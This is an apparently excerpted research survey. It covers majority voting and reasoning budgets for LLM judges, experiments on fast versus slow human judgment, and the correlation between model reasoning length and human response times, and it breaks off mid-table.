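In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) worked out this explanation after seeing the accuracy of GPT-3.5's majority vote on high-school physics questions rise and then fall as the number of votes grew. Their formula for the best number of votes also gives 23 for the example above.

Whether extra votes improve a judge's accuracy can depend on what the judge reads. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a GPT-4 Turbo judge chose between two answers after reading either a debate between two models defending opposite answers or a single adviser's case for one answer. Voting raised the judge's accuracy by four points after debates, but using more than three votes brought no further improvement. With a single adviser, adding votes lowered accuracy by up to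 half a point, possibly because a persuasive adviser arguing for the wrong answer pushed *q* below one half on more of the questions.

With more than two options, the right answer can win the vote without a majority. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote converges on whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model is right 40% of the time, the vote will settle on the right answer when three wrong answers get 20% each, but on a wrong answer when that answer gets 45%. Convergence is slower when the top two answers are close. With *K* votes, *m* possible answers and a lead of *γ* for the most frequent answer over the next, the chance that the vote misses the most frequent answer is at most (*m* − 1) × e^(−*Kγ*²/2). Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

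#### A settled opinion

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many repeated votes a judge needs to reach a stable majority verdict. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each, with the order of the answers randomized. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. Averaged over the questions, the majority verdict from 11 votes had a 95% probability of matching the majority verdict from all 50. The least stable questions required 15 votes.

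These figures measure agreement with the judge's own settled verdict, which may be wrong. The two judges agreed with each other on only 76% of the questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, so even the settled verdict depends on how the prompt is worded.

Adding votes shows more reliably which verdict a judge usually reaches, but it doesn't give the judge any new arguments. If one run in ten notices a decisive flaw in an answer, a majority vote among a thousand runs will almost certainly not reflect it. This helps explain why the gains from voting level off early, as DeepSeek-GRM's mostly did after eight samples.

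Polling different judges can add something that repeating one judge can't, but less than the number of judges suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than about five independent judges.

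#### Forecasting the votes nobody has collected

Short-range forecasts of a voting curve can be very accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two ways of predicting the accuracy of repeated votes by one judge. Treating every vote as an independent draw with the judge's average accuracy gave a typical error of 7.8 points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. A formula that accounted for the judge's tendency to repeat its errors cut this to 0.8 and 0.4 points. For the Qwen3 judges on the first benchmark, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94, and the smallest judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

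Yi Liu used just two labeled runs per question to forecast the accuracy of three votes and of five. Across 18 combinations of task, model and setting, the better of two forecasting methods was off by an average of 0.21 points for three votes and 0.22 for five.

Two runs per question can constrain the accuracy of a three-vote majority much more tightly than the endpoint, which is the accuracy with unlimited votes. Suppose a judge is right half the time overall, and the correlation between two runs on the same question is 0.1. By Liu's bounds, a majority of three must be right between 47.75% and 52.25% of the time, but with unlimited votes, accuracy could be anywhere between 5% and 95%. The two runs show that *q*, the judge's chance of being right on a given question, is usually near one half, but the endpoint depends on whether *q* is above or below one half.

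Extra questions don't remove this uncertainty. Liu's companion paper, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), shows that the curve can be known for certain only up to as many votes as there are runs per question. Two sets of questions can produce identical results over the first nine runs and then diverge. Liu draws five curves that all begin at 75%. One stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips before passing its starting point. In principle, a voting curve can change direction infinitely many times, with smaller and smaller movements.

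### Does accuracy fall at long budgets?

A longer chain of reasoning can introduce new arguments, so the voting limit doesn't apply to it, but it can also introduce new mistakes. Most of the evidence that performance declines with long reasoning budgets comes from models solving problems, and the pattern may be different for judging.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 competition mathematics problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the models off at the limit or added "Wait" to keep them going. The results for the stronger model were:

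| Budget in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Doubling the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Assuming the same gain for the next doubling would predict 61.1% at 16,000 tokens, about six points above the actual result. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy peaked earlier, at about 10,000 tokens, and had dropped by 2.5 points at 16,000. On another mathematics benchmark, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

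The leveling off is much better established than the decline, which is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed, and report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But these counts don't fit the accuracy figures. Beyond 12,000 tokens, the counts show 79 losses and 24 gains, a net loss of 55 right answers, when the model had only about 33 to lose.

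Their individual cases are easier to interpret. On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed the answer to 198 to fix a suspected overcount.

The method of lengthening the reasoning may cause some of the decline. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also used "Wait" to make two small models continue, and accuracy eventually fell when the models could refer back to everything they had written. When the researchers instead kept only the question, the first attempt and the shortest later attempt in the models' working memory, accuracy rose higher than with the ordinary method and stayed stable over a wide range of lengths. They chose short attempts because a model that has gone wrong tends to write more as it tries to recover.

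Performance doesn't always decline with ordinary methods either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer, and the researchers had to build special tasks to bring out the failures. It would be equally unsafe for a forecast to assume that all curves turn down or that none do.

### What an average hides

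On a single question, a model's answer at a given budget is either right or wrong, so its curve consists of jumps. The average over a thousand questions looks smooth because the jumps come at different budgets. As with switching reasoning on, a small average gain from a larger budget can hide many changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The more verdicts change, the less reliably a verdict at the smaller budget predicts the verdict at the larger one.

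In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), doubling the maximum response length from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raised accuracy on accounting, auditing and law questions by 0.21%, well within the margin of error. That average hides turnover in which questions got a readable answer: 130 gained one and 103 lost one, though some of this may be random variation between runs. Most of the responses that reached the length limit were going back and forth between readings of a statute without choosing one.

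In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, a model called MM-Eureka was right 67.9% of the time with no reasoning and 72.8% with its full reasoning. Those two scores don't show that on another 9.6% of the questions, the model reached the right answer partway through and then lost it. If it had always stopped at its first right answer, it would have scored 82.4%.

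Nobody could use that stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. It also gives credit for lucky guesses partway through the reasoning. If luck explained most of the reversals, they would be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Caldarella and colleagues found the opposite, with reversals on 24% of open-ended questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones.

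Forecasting what someone would conclude about a particular question requires the curve for that question. The average curve shows how often more reasoning helps overall, but it can't show on which questions more reasoning will reverse a verdict.

### False ceilings

A curve may also level off because the labels are wrong. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the labels on a two-option test are wrong, at random. A judge that is really right with probability *a* will appear to be right with probability

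*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 7% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge scores only 93%. They also flatten the curve below that ceiling, so a real improvement from 90% to 95% appears as a rise from 84.4% to 88.7%.

Researchers sometimes estimate the ceiling by measuring how well people agree with one another. Yang and colleagues did this for two sets of labels, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the first set, the best judge scored 0.753 and people scored 0.920, which leaves clear room for improvement. On the second, the best judge scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562. Agreement between individual people is evidently not a hard limit, since a judge can match the consensus better than a typical annotator does.

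Another sign of bad labels is that several judges make the same "error". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by one small model and gave the same questions to three language-model judges. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected if the judges' errors were independent. One explanation in the paper is that the judges applied the written criterion correctly and the human label departed from it. This fits the 72 questions outside medicine, where the raters were unanimous on only 5. But the physicians all agreed on the 12 medical questions, so a shared mistake by the judges is more likely there.

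## What happens to human judgments when people get more time?

With more time, people usually answer a little more accurately, at least on questions with a right answer. But most controlled experiments compare answers given within seconds to answers given a few seconds or minutes later. Some records follow people's judgments for weeks or months, but in that time people also hear news and other people's arguments, so those records can't show what thinking alone would do.

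### Three answers to the same question

For their 2018 study, Evans and colleagues could find plenty of slow judgments, such as film reviews, reviewers' scores for academic papers and court verdicts. But none came with a fast judgment by the same person or a record of how long the slow one had taken. So they built a website to collect fast and slow judgments on two kinds of question.

Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, are questions about whether one quantity is smaller than another. Some can be answered with a single fact, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others require several, such as whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. (It is, since the product is about 30 times 3.85 million, or 116 million.) People had to answer without looking anything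 up.

For the other questions, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could use a search engine, and the verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact counted as the right answers.

Each person gave a probability, then had two chances to revise it:

| | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
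| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

People therefore gave their slow answer after at most four and a quarter minutes of estimation, or eight minutes of fact-checking. They could also move on early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds.

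Fast answers were often 50%. With more time, people moved towards 0% or 100%, and they were less likely to change a fast answer that was already confident. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

A confident fast answer therefore predicts the slow answer reasonably well. If someone's fast answer is 50%, they will probably change it given more time, but we can't tell whether it will go up or down. Alice's estimate about the Keynesian response, in Evans's invented example, had this problem.

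### Predicting the slow answer

Evans and colleagues then tested whether an algorithm could predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. They measured error as the average squared difference between the probabilities the algorithm predicted and the ones people gave. If the algorithm predicts 60% and the person says 90%, the error is 0.3², or 0.09.

The point of the exercise was to save money on slow judgments, so they hid most of them from the algorithms during training. In the lighter version, the training data kept the slow answer in 10% of cases, and in the heavier version in only 3%. These are the errors with nothing hidden and with 97% hidden:

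| Prediction | Estimation, none hidden | Estimation, 97% hidden | Politics, none hidden | Politics, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Linear regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Recommender method | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Right answer, full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
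| Right answer, typical human confidence | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The linear regression pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a trend over time, without using the question's wording or the identity of the person answering. The recommender method, a type also used to predict film ratings from the ratings of similar viewers, did about as well as the regression. The neural network, which was meant to model individual people and questions, did hardly better than always predicting 50%.

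Compared with always predicting 50%, the regression cut the squared error on estimation questions by 29% with nothing hidden and by 17% with 97% hidden. On political statements, it cut the error by 10% and 7%, respectively. With 97% hidden, the regression's typical miss (the square root of this error) was about 34 percentage points on estimation questions and 36 on political statements, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%.

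These are poor results, but the test gave the algorithms little to extrapolate from. To keep the test separate from the training data, Evans and colleagues removed each person's medium answer to every test question, along with the fast answer to 80% of them. In most test cases, an algorithm therefore had to predict a person's slow answer without seeing their fast or medium one. It could use other people's answers to the same question, but on average only 2.6 people answered each estimation question and 1.5 judged each political statement.

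#### Confidence grew faster than accuracy

The last two rows of the table come from imaginary models that are given the right answers. One predicts that everybody will give the right answer with certainty, and it does far worse than always predicting 50%. The other predicts the average probability people give when the answer is yes or the average when it is no, whichever applies. It beat every real algorithm on political statements. The right answers therefore help to predict what people will conclude, but only after allowing for how often people get them wrong.

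The error of the model that predicts certainty also measures how accurate people were, though Evans and colleagues don't comment on this. The model's predictions are the true answers, so its error is the average squared distance between people's slow answers and the truth. That average was 0.216 on estimation questions and 0.242 on political statements. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so people barely beat that on the political statements, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

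They were not cautious, however. The error from always predicting 50% shows that their slow answers typically lay 37 points away from 50%. If a person says *p* and that confidence is justified, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)²

Averaged over all the slow estimation answers, this comes to 0.25 − 0.138 = 0.112. The actual error was nearly twice as large. Careless answers and ambiguous questions may explain some of the difference, but people ended up much more confident than their accuracy justified. Many of them had started at 50%, so extra time seems to have raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

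A system that treated growing confidence as a sign of approaching the idealized verdict would have gone wrong here.

### Why the data disappointed

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting slow judgments, for three main reasons.

Fast and slow answers were so similar that there was little change to predict. The researchers advised choosing tasks that need more thought and research, and in which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. Otherwise, people will stop early unless they are paid a lot to continue.

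It was also hard to tell real differences between people from noise. The median person answered only five questions, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill. Recommender methods rely on these differences, because they predict a person's answers from those of similar people. Remedies included collecting more answers per person, offering practice questions and writing clearer ones. Richer answers would help too, since we can learn more about a person from a written review than from a choice among 20 probabilities.

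Finally, there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn what makes a question hard. Evans and colleagues tried several language models, but found it difficult to train them on so little data without overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). They suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast answers, or picking a subject that pre-trained language models already handled well. Language models have improved so much since 2018 that this problem should now be far smaller. Ought has published the data and code.

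In a pilot with paid crowd workers, Evans and colleagues struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the answers to the estimation questions. For the main study, they instead used volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgments, and who may not be typical.

Both tasks had right answers, so the study provides no evidence about preferences or values. Evans and colleagues started a third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. They also pointed out that a fact-checker's published verdict could be treated as a very slow expert judgment. Including such verdicts would extend the curve well beyond eight minutes, but the later judgments would come from a different person than the earlier ones.

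### Does reflection help, or does hurrying hurt?

Fast and slow answers may differ because reflection improves on people's ordinary thinking or because time pressure makes it worse. An experiment with only a fast group and a slow group can't separate these effects.

In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) compared fast and slow groups with a control group that worked at its own pace. They knew of no earlier study of decision problems with all three groups. Their 1,706 online participants each answered twelve problems that can lead people to make statistical mistakes. The best known describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

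| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Earn a bonus if a randomly chosen answer is correct | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

People who hurried did 6.7 points worse than the control group, while those who reflected did only 2.7 points better. The gain from reflection was too small to distinguish reliably from chance, and it shrank further when Lawson and colleagues adjusted for how much statistics people already knew. Without the control group, the experiment would have shown only a 9.4-point difference between hurrying and reflecting, and readers could easily have credited all of it to reflection.

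Another group answered each problem twice, first on impulse and then after reflecting, a design close to the one Evans and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, almost exactly the control group's level. Reflection seems only to have made up for the accuracy lost by answering on impulse. Some of the improvement in the 2018 study could have the same explanation, because its participants had to give their first estimate within 15 seconds.

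Knowledge mattered much more than time. At least a day before the main test, participants answered simpler questions that needed the same rules. One asked whether Sally's car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or both. In the control group, people who got both simple questions for a rule wrong solved 26.5% of the matching problems, while people who got both right solved 68.5%. People who got both right probably differed from the others in other ways too, but the 42-point gap is much larger than the 2.7 points from reflection.

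Lawson and colleagues also describe an experiment in Nairobi that offered people a month's salary for correct answers. People took much longer than usual, but their success rate hardly changed on five of the six tasks. It rose from about 35% to 48% on the sixth, a short test of trick questions that need only basic arithmetic. Extra effort mainly helps people who already have the knowledge to solve a problem.

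#### Better answers without more confidence

In some tasks, a few extra seconds improve accuracy without making people more confident. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people choose the better of two stocks 60 times. Each time, participants saw predictions from four experts and how often each expert had been right.

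People told to decide intuitively took 5.6 seconds on average and made the statistically correct choice 87% of the time. Those told to deliberate took 9.2 seconds and were right 91% of the time. The two groups' average confidence did not differ detectably, whereas in the 2018 study confidence grew with time.

Forst and Glöckner also compared several mathematical models of how people might have combined the predictions. The same type of model fitted most people best in both groups, and deliberation did not noticeably shift people towards step-by-step rules. People may have used the extra seconds to check for mistakes. Everything participants needed was on the screen, so the experiment can't show how people use time to find missing information.

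#### Seven seconds for a headline

Rating news headlines is closer to everyday judgment. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), people rated real headlines on their phones during the day. When they had seven seconds to read each one, they rated false news as more accurate than they did with no time limit, but their ratings of true news didn't change. They also called false headlines "somewhat likely" or "extremely likely" to be accurate more often, so the time limit did more than push them towards neutral answers.

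*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022) found a broader effect. Time pressure made people worse at identifying both true and false news. People tended to call news false whether or not they were hurried, and time pressure didn't change the strength of that tendency. Neither result shows that people would do better if they thought for longer than they normally do, because both compare hurried people with unhurried ones.

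The questions in all these experiments have right answers. When a delay changes people's verdicts on whether someone has broken a rule, as in the experiment Nunes and colleagues describe, it is much harder to tell whether the change is an improvement.

### Judgments revised over weeks and months

The largest long-run record comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political events around the world and could revise them at any time until the outcome was known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 515 of these forecasters and 481 questions, half of which stayed open for at least 81 days.

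Even with that much time, people didn't revise often. They made an average of two forecasts per question, including the first, and the average revision moved the probability by 20 points. The organizers named the top 2% each season "superforecasters", and this group later averaged about five forecasts per question, with an average revision of 11 points.

The people who revised most often were no more accurate than others in their first forecasts, but were much more accurate in their last. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, probably because their first forecasts needed less correction. Atanasov and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final forecasts would have been if every revision had been larger or smaller. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, so on the whole people revised their forecasts by about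 the right amount.

This is the best evidence that people's judgments can keep improving for weeks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation. A forecaster who is asked whether a president will lose power by May 1 has a much easier question on April 30 than in February, even if they haven't thought about it in between. Frequent revisers also looked at more information and were more open-minded thinkers, so others might not gain as much by revising more often. And although the record shows how long each question was open, a forecaster may have spent only a few minutes on a question that was open for 81 days.

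In one randomized comparison in the tournament, about half the participants took roughly an hour of training in finding base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining conflicting sources and updating on new information. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10% in each season. Like the results on statistical rules, this suggests that spending an hour learning a method can improve judgments more than spending it thinking without one.

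Discussion can improve estimates too. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets people revise their estimates in a second round after comparing them with other people's. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested it on questions in natural resource management, including the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. On 12 of the 13 questions, more people moved closer to the truth than moved away from it, though on every question some people's estimates got worse. The study attributes many of the largest improvements to clearing up ambiguous wording, so those people may have improved more because they understood the question better than because they changed their minds about the subject.

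#### Four months without agreement

Long discussion can also leave people roughly where they started. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that brought together superforecasters and specialists in possible threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even with incentives to share the best arguments.

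Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed about a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. It fits this explanation that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

Four months of deliberation, far more than most researchers can pay for, didn't bring the two sides to agreement. They might still agree eventually, with better evidence or a better way of discussing the question.

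People's views can also develop in ways that a probability doesn't capture. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing theories design and run a study together. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars afterwards whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% of the answers reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% were more complicated. Some said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Someone who goes from "my theory is right" to "my theory is right under these conditions" has learned a good deal, but might still answer the original question with the same probability as before, such as 70%.

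### How much of the curve has anyone measured?

In the 2018 study, the longest slow judgments took eight minutes, 16 times as long as the fast ones, or four doublings. Evans's example of long deliberation, read conservatively as five eight-hour days, would take 300 times as long as those slow judgments, or about eight more doublings. The experiments that told people to hurry or reflect cover an even smaller range of times, since their slow answers took only about 1.6 times as long as their fast ones.

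People also do different things as they get more time. Someone who doesn't know the rule behind the Linda problem can only apply their intuition more carefully in 41 seconds, but in five days they could learn the rule or ask a statistician. A curve fitted to the first few minutes wouldn't reflect that improvement, so it could badly underestimate how far people's verdicts will move when they lack knowledge they could find. It could also wrongly predict steady movement in a dispute like the one over AI risk, where four months of argument produced very little.

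## Do people and models find the same questions costly?

Records of human deliberation mostly stop after a few minutes, but psychologists have plenty of data on how long people take to answer questions. If the questions that take people longest also take models the most tokens, the two kinds of effort have something in common. A model's reasoning might then help us estimate what people would conclude from deliberation that nobody has carried out.

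### Response times and reasoning lengths

The two kinds of effort do match to some extent. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used on the same problems, which came from seven tasks:

- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
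- syllogisms
- judging whether a set of statements is consistent
- relational reasoning, such as working out who is tallest from a few comparisons
- intuitive judgments about short everyday scenarios
- ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid

The researchers measured the model's effort in tokens because its processing time depends more on the computer than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

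Within a task, the correlation between people's response time and the model's reasoning length averaged 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the averages for the seven tasks, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the least reasoning, and ARC took the most of both. Five other open-weight reasoning models showed the same pattern.

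The correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven points and mainly shows that grid puzzles take more work than sums, so it is less impressive than it looks. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative about individual questions. Its square is 0.32, so reasoning length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in response times among problems of the same kind.

#### Choosing the better explanation

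A model might get even that far by recognizing what hard problems look like. "Some A are not B" signals a harder syllogism than "All A are B", and a model could learn to write more whenever it sees the first form. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used questions with no such signal. Each one gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance. (The phone is the right answer.)

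Arthur collected answers from 120 people to 160 questions, with 40 questions per person. Longer questions take longer to read, and length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so Arthur removed its effect from both measures before comparing them:

| Model | Correlation with human response time |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
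| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

All the reasoning models matched people better than DeepSeek-V3 did, but the gap between V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the similarity to people evidently doesn't depend on training a model to reason.

Random variation in token counts hides part of their relationship with human response times. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness and averaged the token counts, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32. Human response times are noisy too, which limits how well anything could predict them. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts explained about 35% of the variation that was predictable in principle, so they don't account for most of what makes people slower on some of these questions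 than on others.

#### Questions without an answer key

Of these comparisons, a content moderation experiment is the closest to a judge's work on value questions. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six reasoning models choose between two posts that varied in how offensive they were. When the two were equally offensive, people took 31% longer and the models' chains of reasoning were 51% to 306% longer.

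For individual decisions, the correlation between human time and model effort was 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions by type of offensive language. Averaging removes the quirks of particular people and posts, so both figures can be right. But a forecast of what one person would conclude about one post has to account for those quirks, and at that level model effort explains less than 4% of the variation in human time.

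The length of a model's reasoning may also reflect how much people disagree about a question more than how long they take to answer it. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people rated how likely various conclusions were. The length of Gemini 3's reasoning correlated at 0.50 with the spread of people's ratings, while no model's reasoning length correlated above 0.25 with the time people took.

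### What does reasoning length measure?

Critics responded to the study by de Varda and colleagues in three letters to the journal that published it, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes the exchange.

Marin Dujmović used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is still worth explaining, and that they place it in what a problem demands, not in the steps a solver takes. This reply is enough for forecasts within the range of the data, because a correlation can be useful whatever its cause. But it doesn't justify extrapolating from seconds to days, because if people and models solve problems by different means, we have no particular reason to expect the match to last.

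In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the reasoning altogether. They argue that if the tokens played the same role as thinking does in people, accuracy should rise with more tokens and fall with fewer. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit sums.

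Part of the explanation may be that the problems were too easy. Reasoning models get essentially all the arithmetic right, which leaves no room for improvement. Even so, a model whose answers stay the same at every reasoning budget can't indicate how a person's answer will change with longer deliberation on these tasks.

Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have just learned to write more on harder problems, because their training data pair those problems with longer worked solutions. An earlier experiment by Hu and others, which Hu and Wang describe, counts against the simplest version of this idea. Models trained only to imitate the reasoning of stronger models matched human response times less well (0.34) than the stronger models (0.64), which were trained by reinforcement learning. If the match came from copying long solutions, the imitating models should have matched human response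 times well.

Within arithmetic, Hu and Wang also compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. Across two models, three effort settings and two formats, the models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This doesn't contradict what Vankov and colleagues found, because the 47 include even tiny differences. More persuasively, GPT-OSS-120B's token counts matched a subtler pattern in people, who are reliably slowed down by carrying when a sum is in digits but not when it is in words.

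Yueqing Hu, the first author of that paper, had argued in the third letter that written reasoning may work as scaffolding. On this view, the text helps the model produce the text that follows, without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning needn't be a faithful record for its length to reflect how much thinking a question takes. That seems right for response times, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to set a reasoning budget in tokens. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a 2025 study of open-weight reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps on mathematics questions had little effect on the answer. The amount of useful work in a thousand tokens of reasoning may therefore vary widely from one question to the next.

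Sometimes reasoning length doesn't follow difficulty. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result, yet was less accurate on the two-step task. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning got longer when a problem required a model to keep track of more steps, but not when the problem had more possible states. A question that is hard for a person because it has many possibilities to consider might therefore not lead to longer reasoning in a model.

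### Does the match depend on the effort setting?

Vankov and colleagues varied a model's effort to see whether its accuracy would change. Hu and Wang tested whether effort also changes the match with human times. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on all seven original tasks except ARC. They considered whether the match might improve steadily with effort, peak at medium effort, or stay the same.

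Across the six tasks, the correlation between models' average tokens and people's average response time barely changed with reasoning effort. It was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, but they also hardly changed with effort. The formal test gave only weak evidence that effort made no difference, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it made none as if it made some.

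The larger problem is that the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they used almost exactly as many tokens at high effort as at low, and on the other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length of the reasoning, and it largely did not. They interpret the setting as an upper limit that the models rarely reached, and think training fixed how much the models actually reasoned on each question.

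*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* offers some support for this interpretation. It found that a model's internal state encodes the complexity of a task before any reasoning begins, so a model could set the length of its reasoning in advance. But the reasoning-effort setting can matter more on other tasks. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained on GPT-OSS-120B's high-effort reasoning wrote over 20 times as much as those trained on its low-effort reasoning.

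Even a setting that worked perfectly might have left the correlations unchanged. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of token counts and response times. Suppose that high effort made every chain of reasoning ten times longer. Since

log(10 × tokens) = log 10 + log(tokens)

every point would shift by the same amount, and the correlation would be exactly what it was before. It would also be the same whether the extra reasoning had changed all of the model's answers or none of them. A correlation of this kind shows how a model distributes its effort across questions, and can't show what the model gains from a larger budget.

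### Success and failure on the same question

People and models differ more clearly in how long they persist with a question they are getting wrong. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026; not Hu's co-author) reanalyzed three tasks from the data that de Varda and colleagues released. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't distort the result.

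The table shows how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed ones, after converting Wang's logarithmic estimates to percentages:

| Task | People | Six reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
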